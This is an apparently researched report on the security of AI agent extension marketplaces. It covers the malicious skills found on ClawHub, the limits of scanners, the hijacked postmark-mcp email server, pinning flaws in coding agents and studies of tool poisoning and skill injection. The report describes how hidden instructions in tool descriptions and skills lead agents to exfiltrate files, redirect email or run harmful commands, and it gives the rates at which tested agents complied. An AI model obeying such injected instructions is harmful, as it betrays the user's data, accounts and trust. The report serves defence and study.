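ClawHub, the public marketplace for the AI agent OpenClaw, opened without screening the skills it listed. OpenClaw was created by Peter Steinberger and runs on the user's own computer, where it can run commands, change files and use the network. According to the security vendor HiddenLayer, anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill on ClawHub.

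In early February 2026, Oren Yomtov of Koi, working with his own OpenClaw agent, audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) counted 341 malicious skills, and Yomtov checked every finding. Of these, 335 appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarizers, stock-market tools and the like. Some had names that people might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software. Their documentation looked professional and listed a helper program as a "prerequisite", but the program was malware. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows it was a trojan that could record keystrokes.

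The other six skills were more varied. Two had a backdoor inside a working search function, so normal use opened the backdoor. Three used a fake sign-in program, and one posed as a weather tool and sent out the agent's settings file. A reviewer who looked only at the setup instructions would have missed the two backdoors.

VirusTotal, which collects antivirus verdicts, investigated at the same time. Its *From Automation to Infection* (2026) attributes 314 malicious skills to a single ClawHub account. Most of these are probably among the 335 that Koi found, because both firms traced the skills to files with identical cryptographic fingerprints.

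One attacker was responsible for most of the malicious skills in Koi's audit. Malicious skills made up 12% of the marketplace, but without that attacker's ClawHavoc campaign there would have been six in about 2,500. A limit on how many skills a new account could publish would have slowed the campaign considerably, even without a scanner.

Other counts from ClawHub's early months vary widely. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, identified 49 as likely malicious. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of 3,984 skills from several marketplaces, confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Both counts equal about 2% of the skills studied. Bitdefender, another security company, judged about 17% of the skills it analyzed to be malicious.

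Timing probably explains part of the gap, since a mass upload or a cleanup can change the total quickly. The researchers also counted different things. *ClawdPwned* includes among its 49 skills one that collects full credit card details and makes purchases by itself, and one that helps a user manipulate Reddit votes from several accounts. The first could be a reckless design by an honest developer, and the second harms other people rather than the person who installs it. Koi mostly counted copies of one password stealer. None of these totals shows how many people lost anything.

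By February 16, Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills. Some of the newly counted ones posed as security scanners. Koi offers a skill called Clawdex that checks other skills against Koi's database, and the company also sells protection to businesses. An ordinary user looking for a safety tool on ClawHub would have had trouble telling the real ones from the malicious ones.

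### Five skills that got through

ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal check newly published skills and by adding its own scanner, ClawScan, which used a language model to compare each skill's files with what the skill was supposed to do. ClawHub blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious, and removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the ClawHub marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

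Two skills targeted users of TradingView, a charting site for traders. An account published both on May 17, using the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to deliver a password stealer for Macs. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. This is the most embarrassing failure, because more than 300 known skills had used the same written lure. The malware and the server that delivered it were new, so a search for known files and addresses would have found nothing.

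A third skill delivered Atomic Stealer from the server used in the February attacks. Its author had padded one file beyond the size that many scanners will process, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. The security company JFrog publicly disclosed the skill in March, but ClawHub was still offering it in mid-May. A better scanner might have caught the skill earlier, but once JFrog had published its report, ClawHub could have removed the skill on that basis.

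The other two contained no conventional malware. One was presented as a source of advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before the agent answered any financial question, the skill fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and instructed the agent to always use the referral links in it. The recommendations looked to the user like the assistant's own advice, but the publisher earned commissions from them and could change them at any time.

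The last skill enrolled agents in a cryptocurrency scheme that Unit 42 calls fraud. The agents pooled their users' money in a wallet controlled by the operator. The operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any, and the token then went on public sale. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.

When Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. ClawHub announced on June 1 that NVIDIA would help with screening. NVIDIA's analysis tool now runs on all skills, and the two projects document what each skill does.

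Unit 42's count of five doesn't tell us how often the screening failed, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined. *Technical Report* adds that at least eight manually confirmed malicious skills were still on ClawHub when it was published. Both findings show that harmful skills got through, but we can't estimate from either how many others did. Palo Alto Networks also has a commercial interest in the subject and lists Koi's product among its own, so the reports by Koi and Unit 42 are not commercially independent of each other.

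### Why scanners miss written instructions

Antivirus engines compare files with known malware and look for suspicious code. This works well on harmful programs, but a skill that uses a fake prerequisite may not contain one. VirusTotal describes a supposed Yahoo Finance skill that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. Its setup instructions sent the user elsewhere for the malware, which engines did detect when VirusTotal submitted it separately.

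A simple rule against such instructions would also flag many legitimate skills that need a helper program, because their documentation uses much the same wording. A scanner would have to determine whether the helper comes from a reputable source and whether the skill needs it.

Language models are better suited to this than traditional engines because they can process what the instructions mean. VirusTotal had Google's Gemini 3 Flash analyze each skill's instructions together with its scripts and summarize the behavior. The model identified the Yahoo Finance skill's prerequisite as a typical way to deliver malware. This kind of screening would have made the February attacks much harder to miss. But the scanner reads text written by the attacker, who may be able to influence its verdict through prompt injection.

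The referral skill compared financial products, fetched a current list of them, and earned a commission, all of which are ordinary things for a skill to do. The harm came from presenting biased recommendations as neutral advice. A scanner could flag the instruction to use certain links, but deciding that it was deceptive requires judging honesty, which has little to do with detecting malware.

A scanner can check only what is there when it runs. The startup AIR Security tested this limit with its own skill. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR put the skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram ad. The skill contained no malicious code, only a link to a web page that AIR controlled. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe. AIR then changed the page to deliver a deliberately harmless payload, and says it reached about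 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

These numbers call for caution. The Hacker News (2026) points out that they come only from AIR, which was launching a managed skill marketplace at the time. Three months later, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* said the company had "seized control" of more than 26,000 agents, which makes a harmless demonstration sound like an actual takeover. The basic finding does not depend on the total. A clean scan gives little assurance about a skill that tells an agent to follow instructions on a page the publisher can edit.

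Marketplaces could have scanners flag such links as a risk in themselves and require developers to put the content inside the package, as Google did with the code of Chrome extensions. That would break skills that need current information, such as exchange rates or timetables. A narrower rule could let a skill fetch data but not further instructions, though prompt injection would make it hard to enforce. A later update can also make even a self-contained package malicious, as happened with the email tool server postmark-mcp.

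### What a good scanner does with 10,000 listings

Even an accurate scanner leaves a store with a lot of work when most listings are legitimate. Suppose a store has 10,000 listings, 200 of them malicious, and its scanner catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. These figures are hypothetical, but the 2% malicious share is close to what *ClawdPwned* found.

The scanner correctly flags 190 hostile listings and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 294 of the 9,800 honest ones, or 3%, so only 39% of its 484 flags are correct. About one in 950 unflagged listings is hostile, compared with one in 50 before the scan, but the ten it missed now appear to have passed a security check.

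The share of correct flags depends heavily on how many hostile listings there are to begin with:

| Hostile listings in 10,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Hostile listings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 299 | 6% | 1 |
| 200 | 190 | 294 | 39% | 10 |
| 1,200 | 1,140 | 264 | 81% | 60 |

The last row is close to ClawHub's situation in early February, when almost any flag was credible. The first row is closer to what a well-run store should expect after it has removed the obvious attacks. With fewer malicious skills left to find, a larger share of the scanner's warnings are false alarms, even though the scanner is no worse.

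A store could block every flagged listing, but in the middle case it would turn away 294 honest developers. If it published the listings with a warning instead, most of the warnings would be wrong, and users might learn to ignore them. It could also have people check each flagged listing, which is manageable for 484 listings. But ClawHub had more than 70,000 skills by June 2026, according to HiddenLayer. At the same rates, its reviewers would have about 3,400 flags to check, and 70 hostile skills would still get past the scanner.

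Real flags are also less clear-cut than the arithmetic suggests. ClawHub's *DeepSeep Intergration* (2026), an audit page for a skill of that misspelled name, rates the skill "suspicious" with medium confidence. The skill supposedly connected to DeepSeek's models, but its code was only a placeholder, and its documentation required an access key that the code did not use. ClawScan classified it as incomplete rather than actively malicious. A human reviewer would probably agree but would still have to decide whether to list the skill.

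Careless skills of this kind are common. *Technical Report* found that 13.4% of skills had at least one critical security issue, far more than had a confirmed malicious payload. If a scanner flagged every such skill, many of the flags would help developers fix their mistakes, but the hostile skills would be harder to find among so many flags.

The example also assumes that the scanner's mistakes are independent, which may not be true for attacks like ClawHavoc. Its 335 skills were nearly identical, so a scanner that recognizes one will probably recognize them all, and a scanner that misses one may let in the whole set. Attackers can also test a skill against public scanners and revise it until it passes. A detection rate measured on past malware may therefore overstate how much new malware a scanner will catch.

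OpenClaw acknowledges some of this on its audit pages, where it warns users that a benign verdict "does not guarantee the plugin is risk-free". The warning is accurate, but it is not much help to someone who has no other way to judge the plugin.

### Open listing or strict review

One argument for open listing is that long reviews would discourage extension writers, many of whom are individuals or small teams sharing something they made for their own use. Long reviews would also delay their security fixes. Open marketplaces are also easier for outsiders to study. Koi could audit all of ClawHub within days because the packages were public. No outsider can do the same for the remote servers behind ChatGPT's plugins, however carefully OpenAI reviews them.

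Strict rules can also protect the platform's business. OpenAI requires plugins to do something its products do not already do, bars them from selling digital goods and subscriptions, and rejects those that mainly connect to another company's service without being official. The last rule makes sense for security, since an unofficial connector puts an extra party between users and their data. But if a company has not built a connector for its own service, the rule prevents anyone else from listing one. If people can't find what they want in the directory, many will turn to sources with less careful review, as some Android users did.

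Supporters of strict review can argue that a store's mistakes harm its users, and that removing a malicious skill the next day doesn't help someone whose passwords have already gone to a criminal. Users are also badly placed to protect themselves, because the ClawHavoc skills looked professional and their instructions resembled those of honest software. And being able to publish at once helped the ClawHavoc attackers, who had about 300 skills to upload, more than it helps most honest developers, who have far fewer.

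Strict review seems justified for extensions that run code on the user's machine or can act on important accounts. A delay of a few days and an identity check are minor inconveniences compared with stolen credentials. *ClawdPwned* also recommends that each skill declare the permissions it needs and receive only the secrets its task requires, and that the user confirm individual actions. These measures limit the damage from malicious skills that reviewers miss. A skill that only contains advice on formatting a spreadsheet hardly needs the same treatment, although someone still has to check that it contains nothing else.

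Platforms can also set a higher standard for what they recommend than for what they list. OpenAI may give better placement to plugins that are very useful and have high user satisfaction, and may suggest them in conversation. Those are sensible signs of quality but poor evidence of safety, since malware in the Chrome Web Store had ratings as good as those of harmless add-ons. Many users will still assume that OpenAI has checked any plugin that ChatGPT suggests.

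## Updates, takeovers and version pinning after approval

A reviewer examines only the current version of an extension, but users may keep it for years, and the developer will probably change it often in that time. As with browser add-ons, updates can bring harmful changes as well as fixes. A silent change alters what an extension does or where it connects but keeps its listed name, so users see nothing different in their list of extensions.

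An extension's author may publish altered code after approval. Someone else may take over the web address the extension uses or its repository, where the project's files are stored online. The operator of a remote server may also change the program on it without publishing a new version.

### An email tool that copied its users' mail

Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses' software, maintains a tool server that lets an assistant send messages and track campaigns. On September 15, 2025, a developer with no connection to the company uploaded a copy to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, under the same name, postmark-mcp. According to The Hacker News, the developer released version 1.0.16 two days later, with one added line of code that sent the developer a blind copy of every email an assistant sent through the package. Koi, which discovered the change, called the package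 the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

The usual defenses offered little protection. A user who approved an email saw it without the extra recipient, because the server added that recipient after the host had passed on the call. The model received an ordinary report that the email had been sent, with no hostile text in it. Even a sandbox that let the server contact only Postmark would have let the copies through, because they were sent as part of normal email traffic.

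The developer released all 15 clean versions within about two days, which doesn't support Koi's account of a developer who earned users' trust over those versions and then betrayed it. Any trust the package had came mostly from Postmark's name and code, and perhaps from the developer's other projects. Users who take a long list of versions as a sign of maturity should also check the dates.

The number of victims is also doubtful. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643. Both can be right only if nearly all the downloads fell within a single week, so the weekly figure doesn't describe steady use. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were exposed each day by assuming that 20% of the weekly downloads, or 300, were in active use, that each belonged to a different organization, and that each organization sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Download counts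 usually include repeat installations and automated copying, so the true number of victims may be much lower. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News names an affected organization.

After Koi contacted the developer, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying mail until their users removed them. Koi, which sells a product that detects such changes, advised users to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email. Postmark said it had not developed or authorized the package and that its own services were unaffected.

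### Repositories that change hands

An attacker who takes over an established project also gains its users, as happened when Cyberhaven's browser add-on was hijacked. Many marketplaces list skills and plugins whose files stay in the developer's own repository, so whoever controls the repository controls what users receive next. Control can pass to someone else through a stolen account, a sale, or an account name that the owner gives up and a stranger then registers.

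AIR reports that 925 skills, reaching 134,000 agents, "were hijacked out from under their maintainers" through their repositories. A more cautious reading is that these skills were open to takeover. The sentence comes from a summary of what AIR's own research had demonstrated, and it mentions no attacker, stolen data or harm to users. AIR had also used similarly dramatic language about an earlier, harmless demonstration. Taken literally, the claim would describe a much larger attack than any of the campaigns on ClawHub. A repository that a stranger can claim is still a serious weakness, and the skill's users would have no obvious way to notice the new owner.

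Tool server names in the official MCP registry sometimes disappear and come back, which could mean that a server has a new owner. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports 778 such returns over 89 days. Only 43 of them came with any change to the server's entry, and 12 with a new description. Most were probably brief technical interruptions, and the registry's checks on publishers make it hard for a stranger to reuse a name. However, the data does not include ownership, so it cannot show whether any names changed hands.

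In an article for Red Hat, Kapner recommends that maintainers guard against takeovers by requiring a second person to approve every change, with no exceptions for senior staff, so that an attacker cannot publish hostile code with one stolen account. This is sound advice for a company, but a hobbyist who maintains a skill alone has nobody else to approve changes.

### Remote servers that change without a new version

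A remote server can change completely while the plugin that uses it stays the same, because the plugin package contains only the server's address. Kapner points out in the Red Hat article that changing what the server returns "requires no commit, passes no review," and triggers none of the repository's automated tests. Anthropic similarly warns users about connectors.

Suppose the travel company from the Lisbon example sells its flight-search business. The new owner could add a tool or rewrite an existing tool's description, and a host that had saved the earlier text could detect the change when it next connected. But the owner could leave the text alone and start selling passengers' itineraries. The host would send the same request and receive the same kind of answer as before. An expired web domain creates a similar problem, because the next person to register it may receive the assistant's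 calls.

### How fast registry entries change

Reviewers need to know how soon their findings go out of date. Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry between April 30 and July 28, 2026, while it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. The study compared each server's cryptographic fingerprints from one snapshot to the next. A fingerprint is a short string calculated from a text or file, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different one. One fingerprint covered the server's whole registry entry and another covered only its description.

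This description is a blurb of at most 100 characters. For tool poisoning, an attacker would use the longer tool descriptions that a server sends to the model, and the study did not cover those.

| Time since the first snapshot | Servers with any change to their entry | Servers with a changed description |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% |

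The 30-day figures are the most reliable because the longer-period figures come mainly from the registry's small early population. Three-quarters of the servers never changed their entry, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. The daily rate of change can therefore overstate how quickly a review goes out of date. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If those changes had fallen on a different random set of servers each day, 36% of the registry would have changed within 30 days, three times what Bharti measured.

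A scanner operator with limited resources could recheck only the servers that have changed most often. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their early history and comparing the ranking with later changes. Rechecking the top 5% caught about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed, but only about 10% when servers that joined after the ranking were included. Just 5% of servers had an earlier description change, so the ranking could not order the rest. New servers changed much more often than older ones but had no history to rank.

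Bharti recommends rechecking a server as soon as the fingerprint of its description changes, which would mean about 39 checks a day across the registry. A regular sweep of all servers would cover new ones and any changes the scanner missed. A weekly sweep would add about 2,700 checks a day, which seems manageable for an automated scanner but far too much for human reviewers.

Bharti has a business interest in the recommendation as the owner of mcpindex.ai, a commercial service that screens these descriptions and has adopted both measures. The registry data is public, so others can repeat the main calculations, but not those based on the service's own records. In those records, 747 of 18,543 verdicts (4%) applied to text that the registry no longer published. About half of these were out of date from the start because the scanner had been reading an old copy of the registry.

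The study did not assess whether any change was harmful, and most were probably routine. Users also cannot assume that the unchanged three-quarters are safe, because a server's operator can alter its tools without changing its registry entry.

### What pinning guarantees

Pinning limits an installation to one reviewed version, usually identified by a cryptographic fingerprint of the code. Most plugin repositories use Git, which records each snapshot of a project under a 40-character fingerprint. A reviewer approves one snapshot, and the marketplace stores its fingerprint in the plugin's listing. The user's assistant should then install that snapshot, even if the developer has since published newer ones.

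The protection works only if the program that installs the plugin compares the files it received with the approved fingerprint and stops if they do not match. The marketplace cannot do this for the user, because the files often come straight from the developer's repository.

Pinning keeps code from changing but doesn't make it safe. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have prevented the copying, but pinning it to 1.0.16 would have kept the malicious line. Pinning a skill also doesn't prevent changes to the web pages it links to, like the one AIR rewrote in its demonstration. For a remote server, pinning the plugin fixes only the server's address. A host could separately store a fingerprint of the server's tool descriptions, but it still couldn't check the code that handles the user's data.

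Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version and updates the pin. This can leave users with a known flaw, which matters because many skills contain serious mistakes by honest developers. A company with a security team can keep its pins current, but most individuals will not.

Support for pinning has varied among coding agents. The release notes for *github github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* list it as a new feature of Copilot's command-line tool. The Red Hat article from August 2026 says Claude Code's plugin marketplace doesn't support pinning by fingerprint, and recommends directing users to fixed releases instead. This conflicts with AIR's research, which treats pinning as an existing protection in Claude Code. Perhaps marketplace operators could pin plugins but many had not.

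### Four coding agents that did not check the code

In May 2026, AIR found that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agents install different code and still report that the pinned version was in place. AIR told the companies in June and published its findings on September 17 under the name Plugin4Shell.

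Only an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit the flaw, but pinning exists mainly to protect users from such an attacker, and it failed to do so. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. Their users could have received hostile code without clicking anything, even if they had installed only a reviewed plugin from a marketplace they trusted.

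The repair was simple. The Next Web describes it as a single line that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ. The companies nevertheless responded in very different ways:

| Coding agent | Response | Patch status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed its fix to AIR on June 17 | Fix in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the installed code, which AIR verified on August 12 | Fix in version 0.146.0 |
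| GitHub Copilot | GitHub said the flaw did not affect its service | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google said on August 4 that it was retiring the product, and directed users to its successor, Antigravity | No patch planned |

GitHub argued that its website already blocked the technique. Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Register, adds AIR's reply that Copilot also accepts marketplaces hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket. Copilot users whose plugins all came from GitHub seem to have been well protected, but GitHub could not extend that protection to other companies' sites. A check inside Copilot would cover plugins from any site, and since the check is so small, it is hard to see why GitHub left it out.

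Google's decision leaves existing copies of Gemini CLI vulnerable for as long as people use them. Companies routinely retire products, but developers often leave old tools running in automated systems that nobody checks.

Users also had trouble finding out about the fixes. On September 27, the technology site Digital Matters (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' pages. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 did not mention the fix, though OpenAI's notes for Codex did. The site found no security advisory from any of the four companies and no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw. Many security teams rely on advisories and CVE numbers to decide which updates are urgent.

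Copilot's status may have changed since September. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists new versions of GitHub's command-line tool as late as November 26. Release notes alone may not show whether a product is still vulnerable, since vendors can fix flaws without announcing them, as Anthropic did.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers who used them were not affected. Its headline claim of "millions of agents affected" refers to agents that had the flaw, not to compromised machines. The technical finding has better support, because OpenAI publicly added the missing check and Anthropic confirmed a repair.

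### Signatures, provenance and renewed consent

A pin identifies code but not who produced it. A developer's digital signature lets the host check that a package came from a particular person or project and that nobody has altered it since. Traditional signatures depend on a secret key that the developer must protect for years. Sigstore, an open-source system that the Red Hat article recommends, instead uses short-lived certificates tied to the developer's identity and records each signature in a public log. Red Hat helped found Sigstore and sells a product based on it.

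A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a package. Both npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, support these records. The records can expose a package whose code doesn't match its public repository, but an attacker who controls the repository may be able to produce a valid record for malicious code.

Some security researchers have also proposed signing tool definitions. The developer would sign each tool's name, description and input fields along with a version number, and the host would reject any definition without a valid signature. The host would also record what the user had approved. If a tool's definition changed, the host would suspend the tool until the user accepted the new definition.

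| Measure | postmark-mcp | Takeover of a skill's repository | Plugin4Shell | Changed remote server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pin that the host verifies | Protects anyone who pinned a clean version | Protects existing users until someone moves the pin | Closes the gap | Covers only the address |
| A signature on the package | Helps if the host insists on Postmark as the signer | Helps if the attacker cannot sign as the developer | Helps on the same condition | No effect on the server's code |
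| A provenance record | Could show that the code did not come from Postmark | Little help if the attacker controls the build | Little help for the same reason | No effect unless the operator can prove what is running |
| Signed tool definitions with renewed consent | No help, because only the code changed | Helps if the attacker changes a tool's definition | Helps only in that case | Catches changed definitions but not changed code |

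Signatures would have stopped postmark-mcp only if hosts had restricted who could sign it. The developer could have signed the package under their own name, and a host that accepted any valid signature would have installed it. Hosts would need to check that the signer matched the company named in the listing, much as the official registry checks that a publisher controls a domain.

Asking users to approve a tool again whenever its definition changes might not be very intrusive. If tool definitions changed as often as the registry descriptions in Bharti's study, a user with ten servers would see a new request about once every three months. Definitions may well change more often, but even one request a month would be manageable. The harder problem is that users might not be able to judge the new text, given how few people understood Android's permission screens. A host could help by highlighting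 the changed words and asking for consent only when the change affected what a tool could do.

In a company, an administrator can make these decisions for everyone. According to GitHub's *cli plugin reference*, organizations can set Copilot plugins and marketplaces centrally, and employees cannot then disable those plugins or point them to another source. An administrator can compare a new version with the old one before allowing it, which few employees would have the time or knowledge to do.

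## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions, skills and results

Pinning and signatures can ensure that users get the text a reviewer approved, but not that the text is harmless. In 2023 the description of the AMZPRO plugin switched ChatGPT's replies to English without running any code. An attacker can use a description in the same way to make an assistant open private files or write to the wrong person.

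### Where the text enters

An extension's text can reach the model through a tool description, a skill or a tool's result. The route matters because some of this text is meant to direct the model.

In the Lisbon example, the travel company's tool description is in the model's context before the user asks for a flight, so it can influence the model even if the user never asks for one. Tool descriptions also contain legitimate directions, such as how to write a date, so a model that ignored every direction in them would use the tools badly.

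The model loads a skill in order to follow its instructions. Suppose the travel company also offers a skill for booking trips within an employer's budget, and one step in it is harmful. That step has the same form as the harmless ones, so the model can't reject it just for being an instruction. It has to recognize the harm from the step's content.

A tool's result, such as a list of flights, only has to supply information. Results may include hotel reviews or other text by strangers, so even a legitimate server can pass on an attack without its developer knowing. Hostile web pages pose much the same problem, and the fairly simple rule for both is that the model should use the information and ignore any orders in it.

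That rule doesn't work for descriptions and skills, which carry more authority because the user chose to install them. The software developer Simon Willison argues that models trust any text that sounds convincing, which makes them very vulnerable to confused deputy attacks. Text that comes with an approved tool is likely to be more convincing than a stray sentence in a review.

Skills also last longer than tool results. *SkillGate* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, contrasts passing data with a skill that the agent loads repeatedly, and concludes that the natural time to screen a skill is before installation. Because a skill persists, the harm it does can be delayed. In 192 of the 879 test attacks in *SkillHarm* (2026), the installed skill changes during one task and the damage appears in a later one. A user who supervised only the first task might see nothing wrong.

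### Invariant Labs' disclosure

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which two researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs published on April 1, 2025. They demonstrated the attack on the code editor Cursor.

In one experiment, researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool that added two numbers. Instructions in the tool's description led the model to read private files and send their contents to the server. The files included a login key and the settings file where Cursor often stores credentials for other tool servers. Cursor showed a confirmation dialog, but it hid most of what the model was about to send, so a user would have approved what looked like simple arithmetic.

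The other experiment used two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a hostile one whose tool was again described as only adding numbers. When the user asked for an email to a particular person, the model sent it to the attacker's address instead. The attack did not require the model to call the hostile tool, because having that tool's description in the same context as the email tool's was enough to change how the model used the email tool.

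This is a serious problem for review, because a reviewer could test the email server thoroughly and find no fault. A log that listed only tool names would show only the trusted tool. Expedia's ChatGPT plugin had a mild version of this effect in 2023.

Invariant Labs wrote that many other hosts were vulnerable, including products from Anthropic and OpenAI, but both experiments it described used Cursor. It also sold tools for protecting agents, and ten days after the disclosure it released a standalone scanner for poisoned descriptions, which its *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) presents as a response to its own research. This commercial interest does not weaken the demonstrations much, because the disclosure gave enough detail for others to repeat them. But the disclosure named no victims, and a later census of 14,353 tool servers found no overt poisoning in their descriptions. Most of the evidence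 on tool poisoning therefore concerns what models will do when someone tries it, and very little concerns real attacks.

### How often models followed poisoned descriptions

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of attacks through tool descriptions. They wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 real tool servers with 353 genuine tools. In each case, they added a hostile tool description to a server's genuine ones, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tool it called and the inputs it used. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a genuine tool to do what the attacker wanted.

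Across 20 model settings, the attacks worked 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the average at 34.3%. The models almost never recognized the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request.

These models are now well out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The rates may also understate the danger at the time, because in almost a fifth of the attacks counted as failures, the model called the hostile tool itself, which could be harmful too. On the other hand, the tests left out the approval prompts and filters of a commercial assistant.

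The attacks worked best, 46.7% of the time, when they changed a detail of something the user had requested, as in Invariant Labs' email experiment. Attacks that added an unrelated action worked less often. This makes sense, because sending an email to the wrong address looks almost the same as sending it to the right one. This pattern may hold even after the scores change.

Wang and colleagues also moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions. The moved attacks almost never worked on the small model Qwen3-8b, although attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% of the time when the model reasoned before acting. The researchers think position is part of the explanation. A result is the newest text in the context when it arrives, while a description is one entry in a long list. A model's score on hostile results is a poor guide to how it handles hostile descriptions, so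 each needs its own test.

The researchers concluded that more capable models were often more vulnerable because they followed instructions better. Their results for reasoning support this, since it raised the attacks' success rate for every size of Qwen3 they tested. The evidence on model size is weaker, because Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8b, with or without reasoning.

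### Skills that coding agents agreed to follow

The highest published rates come from tests of skills. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers Google's Gemini CLI and Alibaba's Qwen Code. It is not a security vendor's study; the researchers worked with Transurban, a toll-road company that was deciding how to use such agents.

The researchers started with 471 harmful commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote a description presenting every command as routine setup, which produced 2,826 skill files. The researchers put each file into a project and asked the agent to build a simple web app. Both agents could act without asking for approval.

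Gemini CLI went along with the skill in 95.5% to 96.1% of completed runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three language models that read the transcripts. The higher figure adds cases in which the agent had clearly committed itself but two of the three models missed it. The rates differed little depending on which model had written the description.

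The researchers counted an agent as having "gone along", and the attack as a success, if the agent stated that it would run the command. In 5,629 completed runs, they confirmed only one case in which a command actually ran. They attribute this to their test environment, which cut each run off after 120 seconds and restricted what the agent could change. That may be right, but they write elsewhere that 120 seconds was enough for the agents to run the command or decline it. The study shows that these agents readily agreed to harmful steps, but not how often they would have completed them.

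The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than its narrow range suggests. The rate was 22.4% according to one of the three judging models and 94.8% according to another, because Qwen Code often mentioned the setup step and then moved on without clearly committing to it. One of the researchers labeled a sample of the disputed transcripts by hand, without seeing the models' verdicts, and estimated the rate at 70.9%, with a plausible range of 65.6% to 75.7%. This supports the overall result reasonably well.

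Yang and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on the risk, since they tried only one simple form of deception. But their setup made compliance easier, because the request told the agent to look at the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping to ask. An agent that had to get approval for each command would have given the user a chance to intervene.

The agents explicitly recognized the skill as unsafe in just under 2% of runs. More often, a run failed because the agent overlooked the step or did not get to it. Qwen Code also declined 74 times because the step was unrelated to building a web app, a reason Gemini CLI never gave. Qwen Code ran commands that sent data out of the machine 38.5% of the time, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI. Models evidently differ a good deal in how they treat the same skill, which suggests that developers could improve them.

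Newer agents are also vulnerable. *One Skill, Two Masters* (2026) used a stricter measure, counting an attack as successful only if it took effect and the agent also finished the user's task, which left the user little reason to suspect anything. On the Skill-Inject tests, attacks succeeded 77.9% of the time against Claude Code running Haiku 5.5 and 62.6% of the time against Antigravity, Google's successor to Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate exceeded 85% for both OpenAI's Codex and an agent based on DeepSeek Pro. Haiku and Flash are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so larger ones might do better.

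### Current scores on prompt injection

AI companies publish much lower rates for their newest models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, set in 37 scenarios. An attack had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 on one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which resisted the attacks best among other companies' models, the 15-attempt figure was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%.

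The benchmark leaves out models targeted in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to them. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody designed these attacks specifically for Fable 5.1. Changes to the test can also affect scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later Fable 5.1 card reports 4.8% for the same model, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic also changed the test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase.

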